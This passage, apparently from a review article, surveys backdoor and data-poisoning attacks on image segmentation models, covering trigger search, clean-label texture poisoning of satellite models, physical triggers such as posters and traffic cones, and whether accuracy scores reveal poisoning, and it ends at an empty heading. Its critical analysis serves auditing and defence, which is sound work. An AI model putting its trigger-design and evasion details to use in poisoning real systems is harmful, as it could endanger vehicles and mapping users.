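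The difficulty is that choices such as "circle or triangle" have no values in between, while training methods work by making small adjustments. The search gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each choice with a weighted mixture of the options. The weight of option i is

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here pᵢ is the current probability of the option, gᵢ is random noise that keeps the search from settling too early, and τ is a "temperature". Suppose a circle has a probability of 0.7 and a triangle 0.3. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the circle a weight of over 0.999. The search gradually lowers the temperature, so the mixture turns into a single choice.

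For the car-to-road attack, the search selected a single circle at the centre of the car, an eighth as wide as the car and 40% opaque. The settings were much the same on all three substitute networks, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know the owner's architecture, although all three were convolutional.

To indicate how much the search gained, the table gives the range of ASR, in per cent, when Zhang and colleagues varied each setting on its own.

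| Setting varied | Car to road | Car to person |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 91.9–94.6 | 92.8–93.7 |
| Size | 92.3–95.2 | 91.5–94.5 |
| Number of triggers | 91.5–94.3 | 90.9–93.5 |
| Opacity | 89.4–94.6 | 89.4–93.9 |
| Place | 70.1–94.3 | 90.2–93.5 |

Most settings change the result by only a few points, and the tests don't support the claim that the settings chosen by the search consistently perform best. A Batman logo and a somewhat larger circle both did slightly better than the chosen circle. The main results for car to person and sidewalk to road also match tests that used settings other than those the paper lists as optimal.

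The trigger's place is the exception. The drop to 70% in the car-to-road attack comes from triggers outside the car, while triggers elsewhere on the car still reached 89%. Place made little difference in the car-to-person attack, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

Adding triggers made the attack more effective on large background areas. One small trigger turned 49% of the sidewalk pixels into road, while five turned 93%, probably because they covered more of the sidewalk.

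Placement may also explain why BADSEG outperformed the Influencer attack, which reached 83% in the same paper. The Influencer trigger is kept off the victim, and BADSEG's car-to-road attack drops to 70% under the same restriction. The triggers differ in size and opacity, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives little reason to attribute BADSEG's lead to the search.

The trigger's position may not always matter, either. When Lan and colleagues let their trigger overlap the cars, the ASR changed by less than half a percentage point for most poisoning rates. Their trigger was an opaque, fairly large picture. Perhaps a trigger that strong works almost anywhere in the image, while a small, faint one needs to be on the object.

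### Which classes are easy to attack

Zhang and colleagues choose class pairs by how similar the classes look to the substitute model. Before a segmentation network assigns a class to a pixel, it describes the pixel with a long list of numbers, called features. Averaging these over all pixels of class i gives a centre μᵢ, and the distance between two classes is

d(i, j) = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

This is the straight-line distance between the two centres. On ConvNeXt-T, car and road were the second-closest of 171 possible pairs, after building and vegetation. Cars don't look like roads, but the features also reflect a pixel's surroundings, and cars usually have road around them.

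An attack may need less poisoned data when the target class resembles the victim class, but the evidence is mixed. With car as the victim, the target made little difference to the attack success rate, which was 94% for road, 91% for wall and 93% for sky, even though sky has little in common with a car.

The victim mattered much more. With road as the target, the ASR was:

| Victim class | ASR in % |
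|---|---|
| Car | 94.3 |
| Bicycle | 79.7 |
| Bus | 78.5 |
| Person | 75.0 |
| Truck | 72.6 |
| Rider | 40.5 |
| Motorcycle | 40.5 |
| Train | 1.4 |

Besides the rarity of trains, Zhang and colleagues point to similarity, since the ASR is generally higher for classes more similar to road. But cars are similar to road and very common in street photographs, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Rarity also limits the attack directly, because an attacker can relabel trains only in images that contain them, and these surely make up much less than 20% of BDD100K. Far less data must then have been poisoned for trains than for cars, unless the attacker pasted trains into other images.

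Another of their tests suggests that how common the victim class is matters more than how similar it is to the target class. The model labelled 93% of car pixels as train, although trains are rare and, according to the paper, far from most other classes in feature space. A rare target class doesn't hinder the attack, because every poisoned photograph supplies a new example of a "train". But when the victim class is rare, the model has few examples from which to learn the backdoor.

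It makes sense for an auditor to check the common object classes first as possible victims. A class that is rare or looks nothing like the victim could still be the target.

### Transformers and the Segment Anything Model

The networks above are mostly convolutional, so they build up their output from small neighbourhoods. Transformers can relate distant parts of an image more directly. Zhang and colleagues ran all their attacks on three transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T, and the ASR was 89% to 98%. It was usually slightly lower on ViT-B and DeiT-S than on Swin-T. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because ViT-B and DeiT-S spread attention over the whole image, which weakens the signal from a small trigger.

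Lan and colleagues found the transformer SegFormer easier to backdoor than their two convolutional networks, but it largely resisted the sticker-like patch that Brosch and Maag tested. Using a transformer is therefore not a reliable way to prevent backdoors.

A user of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) points to an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns the object's outline without naming a class. There is no label to swap, so Zhang and colleagues altered the outlines in the training data. They tested the attack on a small version of SAM 2, using photographs of laboratory vessels. When the trigger was present, the model distorted the outline, returned nothing or outlined an object that wasn't there. The ASR was 92% for the nonexistent objects and 91% for the other two results.

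These figures are hard to compare with the others because the paper doesn't define when an altered outline counts as a success. They point to a risk for owners who further train a model like SAM on data from an untrusted source. They don't show that the public release of SAM has a backdoor.

### What each attack leaves in the training data

All of these attacks leave at least one region whose label contradicts the image, but they differ in the size of that region and what accompanies it. The networks, datasets and poison rates vary too much to rank the attacks by the ASR column.

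| Attack | Trigger | Labels changed | ASR in % | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-Free | high-contrast grid on the object | the object with the grid | 60–79 in rebuilt versions | objects of several classes with the same patch and the same wrong label |
| Influencer, near the victim | small picture next to the victim | the whole victim class | 55–95 | the same picture next to mislabelled objects |
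| Influencer, scattered labels | small picture in a random place | the victim class and 50,000 other pixels | 67–97 | coloured grain across the mask |
| ConSeg | pasted natural object with its correct label | the victim class, including 20 pixels in context classes | 94–100 | the same cut-out in many images, and isolated pixels inside the mislabelled object |
| RGB-thermal | texture in colour, checkerboard in thermal | one object | 39–89 | one mislabelled object among correct ones, with a patch in both images |
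| BADSEG, whole class | faint shape on the object or several across the background | the victim class, or a background area for phantom objects | 91–98 | a repeated faint shape, with missing or invented objects in the mask |
| BADSEG, single or red cars | faint shape on the chosen car | only the chosen cars | 89–99 | mislabelled cars that share a faint shape, and sometimes a colour |

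## Attacks that replace a surface and leave the labels alone

The attacks described so far all depend on false labels. Bishoff and colleagues also tried attacking their satellite models by changing only the images. This texture attack made the models label 89% to 91% of an inserted patch of foliage as building, not far below the results for the black line and square. However, Bishoff and colleagues left out several tests that would show what the models had learned.

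### Foliage where the roofs were

Bishoff and colleagues took a foliage image from the same satellite collection that the models had not seen. In 10% of the training images, they replaced the building pixels with this foliage. They left the masks alone, so the foliage lies in regions that carry the label "building". In the notation used earlier for the black line, the altered image and its mask are

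x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·A(t) and y′ = y

Here x is the original image, t is the foliage image and y is the mask. m is 1 at building pixels and 0 everywhere else. A crops, resizes, rotates and recolours the foliage, with new random settings for each poisoned image. The attacker never edits a mask but needs to know where the buildings are, so read access to the masks helps.

Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the same texture over another surface, such as a road, and the model should label that area as building.

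The random alterations are meant to stop the model from memorising one fixed pattern. If every poisoned roof showed the same trees at the same size and angle, the model could learn to recognise a particular bright crown next to a particular gap, and the backdoor would fail when the texture appeared at another scale. Because the crop, size, angle and colour change each time, the copies share only a general roughness, with lit clumps and dark gaps between them, and the model has to link that roughness to "building". The reasoning is sound, but Bishoff and colleagues did not test it by training a model without the alterations.

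They compare the poisoned images to buildings with roof gardens. This makes the unchanged label seem legitimate, since a building with plants on top is still a building. The comparison also fits their aim of designing an attack that someone could carry out with real materials.

### Victim and target

Bishoff and colleagues use "source class" to mean the victim class, foliage, in the line and square attacks, but the target class, building, in the texture attack.

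| | Line or square | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| "Source class" in the paper | foliage | building |
| Victim class | foliage | none fixed; whatever the texture covers |
| Target class | building | building |
| Trigger | black shape | foliage texture |
| Change to the masks | foliage becomes building | none |
| Pixels that count towards the ASR | real foliage in an image with the trigger | pixels under the inserted texture |

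### How often it worked

The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the line and square results for comparison.

| Input design | Texture | Line | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 88.9 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| RGB only | 90.5 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Early fusion | 90.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Late fusion | 91.1 | 93.7 | 92.8 |

Bishoff and colleagues summarise all their attacks as more than 90% successful, which isn't quite true of the texture attack on the near-infrared model.

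That model has the lowest ASR for the texture and the line and is tied for the lowest for the square. The texture result slightly strengthens the case that it is the most robust of the four designs. But if all four were equally robust, one of them would still have the lowest ASR in all three attacks about one time in sixteen, and a model with an ASR of 89% for the texture is hardly safe.

The texture attack scored 1.7 to 3.9 points below the line and square attacks, depending on the design and the shape. The two rates measure different things, so this gap can't be read as the effect of leaving the labels alone. Bishoff and colleagues count real trees, with their ragged edges and shadows, for the line and square, but for the texture they count the area they pasted in.

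Some of that area may have been building already. If buildings cover 15% of the ground and the model labels all the texture on them as building, an overall ASR of 90.5% would mean an ASR of 88.8% everywhere else.

The rates also don't show how many pixels change class for each pixel the attacker alters. The black square covers about 0.24% of a satellite tile and causes the model to label most of the tile's foliage as building. The texture affects only the pixels it covers, so creating a phantom building the size of a warehouse takes a piece of texture that large.

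It is also unclear where the test patches went. Bishoff and colleagues say they inserted the texture at random. If they had scored those pixels by what was underneath, pixel accuracy should have dropped, because "building" would be wrong on roads and lawns. Instead, the RGB model's accuracy rose from 0.868 to 0.872, about what one would expect if the texture covered 11% of the pixels and "building" counted as correct there. But accuracy could also have risen if the patches replaced only buildings, as in training, because "building" would then be correct and the surroundings could have helped the model. Their description is evidence against this, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

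### Telling pasted foliage from real foliage

At a poison rate of 10%, if buildings and foliage cover equal areas, only one in eleven foliage-like pixels in the training data is labelled "building". A model that couldn't tell real foliage from the false roofs would do best to label all of it foliage, and the ASR would be close to zero. "Building" would become the better guess only if buildings covered more than ten times as much ground as foliage.

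So an ASR around 90% means that the models found some difference between the inserted foliage and real foliage. If they had labelled most foliage as building, including ordinary trees, their accuracy on unaltered images would probably have dropped. Bishoff and colleagues don't report a separate foliage score for the poisoned models, but if foliage covers a fifth of the ground, misclassifying a tenth of it would lower pixel accuracy by two points. The RGB model's accuracy was 0.868 with poisoning and 0.865 without. A gain elsewhere could still have offset a small loss on foliage, since the line and square models gained almost five points on clean images, which nobody has explained.

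The difference is harder to identify. It may have been the building-shaped outline of the foliage in training, although that would not help with patches of another shape. The random alterations may have introduced other differences. Resized trees have crowns of the wrong size, recoloured trees have odd shades, and rotated trees have shadows that point in a different direction from the others in the image. The pasted foliage may also have a sharp edge. Any of these would let a model detect pasted foliage without learning anything about foliage on roofs.

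If the models relied on such traces, the roof-garden comparison explains why the label might look acceptable but does little to explain the trigger, because real plants on a real roof would have normal crowns and shadows.

### The missing controls

The most obvious gap is how an unpoisoned model labels the same patches. Its foliage score implies that it labels at most a quarter of real foliage as building, but pasted foliage differs from real foliage. A pasted patch might have straight edges, as a roof does, and Bishoff and colleagues don't state the size or shape of the patches. The baseline is probably far below 90%, so most of the effect should come from the poisoning, but the exact share is unknown.

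They also tested only one poison rate, so their results don't show whether 200 poisoned tiles would be enough instead of almost 2,200. A number that small may not be enough. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks on image classifiers generally need more poisoned images than attacks with false labels and still succeed less often.

Foliage was the only texture tested, and building was the only target class. Foliage may be an unusually hard choice, because the model has a separate class for it and sees correctly labelled examples throughout the training data. A texture that appears nowhere else in the data, such as a printed pattern, would have no correctly labelled examples to counteract the poisoned ones, so it might need fewer poisoned images. But foliage on a building can pass for a roof garden, and a printed pattern would lack that innocent explanation.

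The test patches apparently came from the same foliage image as the poison, since Bishoff and colleagues describe inserting "the poisoned texture". The result therefore doesn't show that foliage from another image would activate the backdoor. Research on classifiers provides indirect evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than the attacker intended. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a search for triggers in 125 poisoned models for each of four datasets. The triggers it found often had a very different texture from the originals and were usually more effective. A model with a foliage backdoor might also respond to gravel or netting, but nobody seems to have tested this.

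Testing all of this would take little effort. Someone could run an unpoisoned and a poisoned model on the same patches, using foliage from several images, with and without the recolouring, and report the score for ordinary foliage next to the ASR.

### Why covering the whole roof may matter

Leaving the labels alone usually makes an attacker's job much harder. Parsons and Li (2026) explain in *Mirage* that an attacker who can change labels teaches the model the false answer directly, while one who can't must get the model to learn the trigger as part of the target class's natural appearance.

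Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested the closest face-recognition equivalent of the texture attack. Their simplest method adds photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses, labelled with the correct name. The attacker hopes the model will then mistake one other chosen person for the target person whenever that other person wears those sunglasses. When such photographs made up 5% or 10% of the target person's images, the ASR was 21% to 57% for two pairs of people and below 2% for the other four pairs.

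The texture attack uses the same idea and worked much better, probably because sunglasses leave most of the face visible. The model can fit the correct name from the face alone, without learning much about the glasses. A building covered in foliage has no visible roof, so the model has to get the label from the foliage or the surroundings. The attack is also easier at test time because the texture covers the surface it is meant to disguise, whereas the face around the sunglasses is still evidence for the wearer's real name.

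Turner and colleagues used a milder form of this idea in an early clean-label attack on classifiers. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they first altered images of the target class to make their normal features harder to learn, then added the trigger. Dao and colleagues built a version with faint digital sunglasses, but it mostly failed, reaching 69% at best and nearly zero for four of the six pairs. So weakening the normal features isn't enough by itself. Dao and colleagues think their trigger was too faint and too unlike real sunglasses, and the foliage had neither problem.

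### Small changes that nobody sees

Other clean-label attacks avoid putting a visible trigger in the training data. In the attack by Saha and colleagues, also covered in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the poisoned images look like ordinary examples of the target class. The attacker changes their pixels slightly so that their features inside the model are close to those of images with the trigger. The model learns to connect those features with the target class, and the attacker shows the trigger only after training.

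Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, works with the training process instead. A model learns by computing a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker calculates the gradient that would teach the model the false answer and then changes the poisoned images, whose labels stay correct, until they produce nearly the same gradient. The quantity to minimise is

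1 − (∇L_poison · ∇L_attack) / (‖∇L_poison‖ ‖∇L_attack‖)

It is zero when both gradients point the same way, and training on the correctly labelled images then moves the model in the direction the attacker wants. Geiping used the method to make a model misclassify one chosen, unmodified image. Dao and colleagues used the method with sunglasses and reached an ASR of 86% to 100% while changing each pixel by at most about 7% of the brightness range. Their attacker knew the architecture of the owner's model.

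The texture attack is much cruder than these. It needs only a foliage image and the position of the buildings, with no substitute model or optimisation, but the change it makes is large and easy to see. Calling both the texture attack and the gradient attack "clean-label" can therefore mislead an auditor, because the labels match what a person sees only in the gradient attack.

Small perturbations can affect a segmentation model's training, but whether they could plant a backdoor is still an open question. *UnSeg* (2024) uses them to make images useless as training data for segmentation, without planting a backdoor. A lane-detection attack in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) exploits the step in which training software shrinks the images. The full-size image matches its annotation, but slight changes to the pixels turn the shrunken version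 into a different scene, for which the annotation is wrong. Segmentation software often shrinks images too, so the same attack might work there.

### The same association in honest data

If a tenth of a city's roofs had real gardens, the masks would correctly label them as buildings, and a model might learn that some kinds of greenery mean "building" even though nobody had tampered with the data. Bishoff and colleagues describe something similar, an attacker who exploits an inherent property of the dataset. Dao and colleagues found that a backdoor can arise naturally when an object resembles features of the target class.

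Real roof gardens and poisoned roofs could cause the same errors, so odd behaviour on a green patch doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data. The training images differ, because real roof gardens vary and come with walls, paths and consistent shadows, whereas the poisoned roofs all contain pieces of one image. The attacker also knows in advance which texture to use, while someone exploiting an honest mistake would have to discover it first.

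Accidental triggers are also a problem for the attacker because they can expose the backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that unintended objects could set off their backdoors, and a foliage backdoor triggered by parks and hedges would soon be noticed.

### Later work

Research on segmentation backdoors has mostly overlooked the texture attack. Zhang and colleagues say that poisoning a segmentation model requires changing the pixel labels, and they leave the texture attack out of their comparison. Brosch and Maag also omit it from their list of attacks, and in their threat model the attacker changes the labels.

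No segmentation attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a texture or material trigger with unchanged labels. Jiao and colleagues optimised a coloured texture for RGB-thermal models but relabelled the cars that carried it, and *ConSeg* uses natural objects as triggers but also gives the victim class false labels. An older paper, *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gave its triggers the texture of the target class and used them to backdoor general-purpose vision models. The backdoor remained after further training for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. Getting a model to associate a trigger with a class it resembles is easier than getting it to associate foliage with buildings.

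The closest recent work concerns LiDAR, which measures a scene with laser pulses and records it as points in space. *MOBA* uses a material, titanium dioxide, as its trigger because it reflects laser light well in many conditions. Parsons and Li class MOBA as an attack that changes labels.

Their own attack leaves the labels alone. They used a substitute model to optimise a cluster of 250 points until it resembled the local shapes by which detectors recognise cars, then added it to cars in the training data. Afterwards, one detector classified pedestrians and cyclists with the same cluster as cars 73% of the time, at a poison rate of only 0.5%. This suggests that a clean-label attacker doesn't always need to poison a tenth of the data, at least with a carefully optimised trigger. But the detector only has to classify and locate whole objects, so the result is little evidence of how well a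 plain texture would work at that rate in segmentation.

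## Whether the triggers work in the physical world

Of the attacks on segmentation models described so far, only the Influencer attack has a reported test with a physical trigger placed in front of a camera. Lan and colleagues printed their Hello Kitty picture and photographed it, and the poisoned models labelled 60% to 64% of the car pixels in the new photographs as road. The success rates for the other attacks come from existing photographs, nearly always with a trigger added by software.

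### Three meanings of "physically realisable"

Bishoff and colleagues call their texture attack "physically realizable". The phrase can mean that someone could build the trigger, that researchers pasted a picture of the physical trigger into existing images, or that someone built the trigger, photographed it and tested the model on the photographs. The table classifies each attack by the evidence behind the success rates in the earlier sections.

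| Attack | Physical version | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Black line on photographs | perhaps tape on the lens | could be built |
| Black line or square on satellite images | dark sheeting on the ground | could be built |
| Object-Free | printed grid on the object | could be built |
| RGB-thermal | patch with one pattern in colour and another in heat | could be built |
| BADSEG | translucent sticker | could be built |
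| Satellite texture | planting on the ground | imitated digitally |
| ConSeg | parked motorcycle | imitated digitally |
| Influencer | poster | built, photographed and tested |
| Wall or grass already in the scene | the wall or grass itself | photographed and tested, with nothing to build |

The satellite texture attack is more realistic than the black square because its trees come from a real satellite image. But software cut out the trees and pasted them in, and the test used no satellite photos of a surface actually planted to act as a trigger.

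In the experiment in the last row, Li and colleagues used walls as the trigger. Their test photographs showed real walls in varied light and from many angles, and the models still labeled 72% to 76% of the person pixels as palm. This is good evidence that a real object can activate a segmentation backdoor. It is weaker evidence that posters and stickers can, because the models had also learned the trigger from real walls.

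### A poster on a tree

For the printed test, Lan and colleagues trained one DeepLabV3 model for each version of their attack, with 10% of the Cityscapes images poisoned. They printed the trigger on a sheet measuring 841 mm on each side and put it on roads, trees and roadside posts. (The paper's main text gives the size as 840 mm², which would be a sticker 29 mm across.) They filmed each scene with and without the sheet, from similar angles, and took 265 frames from the videos. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

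| Version of the attack | Edited Cityscapes images | Printed sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a random place | 72.3 | 60.2 |
| Trigger next to a car | 87.1 | 63.5 |
| Scattered false labels | 95.1 | 64.3 |

With the printed sheet, the two improved versions lost nearly all of their lead. Scattered labels gave a 23-point advantage on edited images but only a four-point advantage with the sheet. The four-point gap may be chance, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and 265 of them contain much less independent evidence than 265 separate photographs would.

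Between 36% and 40% of the car pixels did not turn into road. An average can't show whether most cars lost some of their pixels or some cars vanished while others stayed whole. Lan and colleagues show all three outputs for only one scene. In that scene, the random-place version left part of the car visible and the scattered-label version removed the car. They don't give the distance to the camera, the number of scenes or the results for each surface, so readers can't tell where the poster failed.

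The reference labels came from an unpoisoned DeepLabV3 model rather than from people. This probably explains why the clean scores were about 88%, compared with 73% on Cityscapes. Two models of the same design tend to make the same mistakes, and any mistake they shared counted as correct.

There is also no ASR for the unpoisoned model on the same frames. If the reference labels came from the recording without the sheet, as the example suggests, a small camera movement between the two recordings would put road where the reference has car, and this would count as a successful attack. That could hardly produce a 60% ASR by itself, but it could add a few percentage points.

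### Cones, mud and real vehicles

Lane detection is the closest task with more evidence from physical tests. Some lane detectors are segmentation models that classify each pixel as lane marking or not. Attacks on lane detectors shift, bend or delete the predicted lanes instead of swapping one object class for another.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying down, placed close together near the lane boundary. On a public dataset, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the data poisoned. They then used real cones to test the attack on two unmanned vehicles, and a vehicle crossed its lane and hit a roadside bush. None of the segmentation backdoor tests described here checked whether the error changed how a vehicle drove. Lan and colleagues measured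 mislabeled pixels, and a planner that combines many frames or has other sensors might not act on them.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add a cone or a patch of mud to the training images, at the spot where a substitute model was most sensitive. Their attacker knows the type of model that the owner will train. The ASR was 62% on 50 real examples of mud, compared with 68% to 77% on edited images in normal light, depending on the model. If the 50 examples were independent, the true rate for real mud could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%, so it may have worked nearly as well as the generated mud or much worse. Liao and colleagues also placed a cone in four real driving scenes and report that it consistently caused the intended errors.

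Results from image classification suggest that small triggers may work poorly in the physical world. Dao and colleagues' sunglasses attack succeeded at least 85% of the time in its strongest form. They also tested the method with a tennis ball as the trigger, photographing cats with the ball indoors and outdoors and at various distances, and the model misclassified only 5% to 36% of those cats. They think this is because sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, while a ball leaves the cat in full view. A roadside poster also leaves the car in full view, though an attacker who can change labels, as Lan and colleagues could, has a much easier task.

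### What changes in front of a camera

In the poisoned Cityscapes images, the Hello Kitty picture is always 55 pixels wide, but the width of a printed sheet in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and images 1,024 pixels wide, an 841 mm sheet facing it is about 55 pixels wide at 14 metres and 30 pixels wide at 25 metres. Lan and colleagues' digital tests reached 73% with a 55-pixel trigger but only 14% with a 30-pixel one, which suggests that a distant poster is hard for the network to detect at all. Each model was trained and tested on the same trigger size, so the figures don't show how a model trained on 55-pixel triggers would react to a smaller poster.

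Angle matters even more for a sheet on the ground. If the same camera were 1.5 metres above the road and the sheet lay flat 15 metres ahead, the sheet would appear about 50 pixels wide and 5 high, too thin for anyone to recognise a cartoon cat on it. Lan and colleagues put the sheet on roads in some scenes but don't say whether it lay flat or stood upright.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, measured how viewpoint affects a related attack, which makes a classifier mislabel one particular car without any trigger. Geiping's gradient method worked well only when the test views were close to the one the attacker had used. Digitally altering the attacker's pictures of the car did not help the attack work from new views, and Chen and colleagues conclude that digital transformations differ fundamentally from physical ones.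 This casts some doubt on whether the random rotation and recolouring in the satellite texture attack can substitute for real variation, although Bishoff and colleagues applied those changes to the poisoned training images, where they may help more.

Poor light seems to weaken the triggers less. In Liao and colleagues' edited images, the ASR for mud was 5 to 7 points lower at night than in normal light. For the cone, which stands out better in the dark, it was 2 to 4 points lower. But they painted the triggers into photographs taken at night. A real trigger might receive less light than a painted one, or a headlamp might wash it out.

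Other objects can also hide part of a trigger. Liao and colleagues report that their cone trigger still worked in scenes with pedestrians and vehicles, but they don't relate the result to how much of the cone was visible. Nobody seems to have tested how much of a poster a parked van can cover before the backdoor in a segmentation model fails.

Physical triggers are harder to make for satellite models that use near-infrared light, which people can't see. The near-infrared band that Bishoff and colleagues used covers 860 to 1,040 nanometres, where living foliage is bright. Green paint or plastic grass might look like foliage in a colour image but quite different in that band, so an attacker might need living plants. Dark sheeting is a little easier because Bishoff and colleagues' image preparation sets the darkest 1% of pixels in each band to zero. The sheet therefore doesn't have to be perfectly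 black, but it has to be among the darkest things in the image in every band, including near-infrared.

Weather also changes the model's input. When Bishoff and colleagues added simulated snow to the images, the unpoisoned RGB model's overlap score for foliage dropped from 0.75 to 0.27, while the early-fusion model's dropped only from 0.76 to 0.63. They did not run the poisoned models on those images, but a foliage trigger might well stop working for an RGB model in snow.

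### A square of 25 metres

The satellite images in these tests show between 0.3 and 0.7 metres of ground per pixel. At 0.5 metres, the black square of 50 by 50 pixels has sides of

50 × 0.5 m = 25 m

and an area of 625 m², more than two tennis courts. At 0.3 metres per pixel the sides would be 15 metres, and at 0.7 metres they would be 35. An attacker could buy that much sheeting, but anyone nearby would notice it.

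Each tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels covers 512 by 512 metres at this resolution. The model processes one tile at a time, so the sheet can affect only the trees in its own tile. The attacker also doesn't know where the owner will cut the image into tiles, and if a cut ran through the sheet, neither tile would show all of it.

Covering a roof with foliage is a smaller job than laying out the black square. A house roof of 10 by 12 metres has an area of 120 m², about a fifth of the square's, and fills 480 pixels. But covering a roof achieves nothing once the model is in use, because the poisoned model would correctly label it as building. The attacker has to put the foliage on open ground or a road, where 120 m² of it produces a false building of at most 120 m². The black square takes more work but could change the label of every tree in 26 hectares.

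An attacker could plant roofs before training so that the satellite photographs the poison. With buildings on 15% of the ground, a tile contains about 39,000 m² of roof, and the attack used almost 2,200 poisoned tiles. Some of them probably show the same place from different angles, but the attacker would still have to plant roofs across whole districts, which is unnecessary for anyone who can edit the image files.

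### Triggers that someone can take down

A physical trigger also has to stay in place until the target camera arrives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FRBAT* that this is a basic weakness of visible triggers. In their example, a passer-by could notice a bomb sticker on a traffic sign and remove it before the target vehicle arrives.

Their alternative is fluorescent ink, which is invisible until the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They tested it on a traffic-sign classifier, using a real sign on a closed road. In daylight, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time at one and two metres, and they list no daytime results for three or four metres. At night it still worked at four metres, but the success rate fell to 50% at one of the angles. A car at 50 km/h covers four metres in about 0.3 seconds, and someone has to stand nearby with the lamp. These limits may be a bigger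 problem for the attacker than a visible trigger would be.

The argument that someone would remove a physical trigger applies best to stickers on signs, since road authorities keep signs clean. A cartoon poster on a tree might stay up for weeks because nobody has a reason to connect it with cars. If the trigger is two cones with one lying on its side, a driver might well pick up the fallen one, and the trigger would be gone. Removal isn't a problem when the trigger is a wall or a lawn that was already there.

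### Ordinary objects that set off a backdoor

The more variation a trigger tolerates, the more likely it is that something else will activate it. Dao and colleagues measured this with people. In one attack, the model was supposed to mistake a person for someone else only when that person wore a fake beard. The attack worked 99% of the time with the beard and 51% with objects that merely resembled it. With sunglasses as the trigger, the rates were 98% and under 1%. So a trigger can be both reliable and specific, but the attacker may not know in advance whether theirs is.

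Other people wearing the trigger also activated the two backdoors 13% and 14% of the time. Dao and colleagues reduced these rates to 4% and 3% by adding a penalty when they computed the poison, but it hardly changed how often look-alike objects activated the backdoors. They point out that an attacker can't foresee every such object.

Liao and colleagues say false activations are inevitable once a model is in open use. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2% on images without a trigger, using triggers chosen to look sufficiently unlike anything in the clean data. It isn't clear whether this is the share of images in which the lane detector failed or the share of harmless patterns that their similarity measure mistook for triggers. If the detector failed on about one ordinary image in twelve, its owner would soon notice the problem.

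Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by using an unusual trigger, a pair of traffic cones in a specific pose and position. A single cone does not activate the backdoor, and they found no such pair in common traffic datasets. However, this trigger is harder to use in the field, because the attacker must place the cones precisely and the backdoor activates only when the vehicle is at a certain distance.

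Segmentation attacks on a whole class are more likely to be exposed than the face attacks. A poster that hides cars affects every passing vehicle whose model has the backdoor, not only the attacker's target. ConSeg may be even easier to expose, since its backdoor responded to pasted motorcycles that were not in the training data. If real parked motorcycles have the same effect, the model would miss riders on ordinary streets, and an owner who examined these errors would find a motorcycle nearby each time.

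## Checking accuracy scores for signs of poisoning

Accuracy scores are the easiest thing for a model's owner to check. Bishoff and colleagues conclude from their scores that an owner is less likely to detect the texture attack than the line or square attack. Their evidence is weak because part of it is a score that the owner can't compute, and the rest is an unexplained jump in the accuracy of the line and square models that may have nothing to do with the poison.

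### The scores behind the claim

The table gives the clean and triggered scores of the satellite models.

| Input design | No poison, clean | Line, clean | Line, triggered | Texture, clean | Texture, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.687 | 0.758 | 0.765 |
| RGB only | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.767 | 0.774 |
| Early fusion | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
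| Late fusion | 0.764 | 0.843 | 0.691 | 0.766 | 0.772 |

The scores for the black square are within 0.002 of those for the line.

Bishoff and colleagues found that on clean images, the texture models score about the same as the unpoisoned models, while the line models score much higher. When the trigger is present, the line models' scores drop by about 0.15 and the texture models' scores rise slightly. Both attacks succeed about equally often (92% and 91% on the RGB model), so they call the texture attack stealthier. They did not test an automatic detector or a human inspector.

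### Forty standard deviations and three

Training the same network twice on the same data gives slightly different scores, so a shift only means something if it is larger than this random variation. Bishoff and colleagues trained five unpoisoned RGB models from different starting points, and the standard deviation of their mIoU was 0.002. In these units, the two attacks shift the RGB model's clean score by

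- line: (0.841 − 0.761) / 0.002 = 40
- texture: (0.767 − 0.761) / 0.002 = 3

Chance can't explain a shift of 40 standard deviations. A shift of three is weaker evidence than it seems, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that, an unpoisoned model trained once more would differ by 0.006 or more in roughly 5% to 10% of cases, depending on whether 0.761 is the average of the five runs or the result of one. RGB also has the largest texture shift of the four designs. The other three shifted by 0.001 or 0.002, which is at most one standard deviation if they vary as much as the RGB model does.

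Both calculations need the score of an unpoisoned model trained in the same way. An owner with a single doubtful dataset has only the score of the model trained on it, say 0.841, which doesn't look wrong on its own.

Comparing a model's accuracy with a published score for the same dataset is an unreliable way to detect poisoning, because image preparation also affects accuracy. Bishoff and colleagues trained identical models on RGB images they had prepared from the raw satellite data and on the RGB images supplied with the dataset. The supplied images gave 1 to 2 points more pixel accuracy. The texture attack changed the RGB model's pixel accuracy by 0.3 points, so a small difference in image preparation would hide it. The line attack's 4.8-point change would still stand out, but an owner might attribute it to better image preparation.

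### A score that went up

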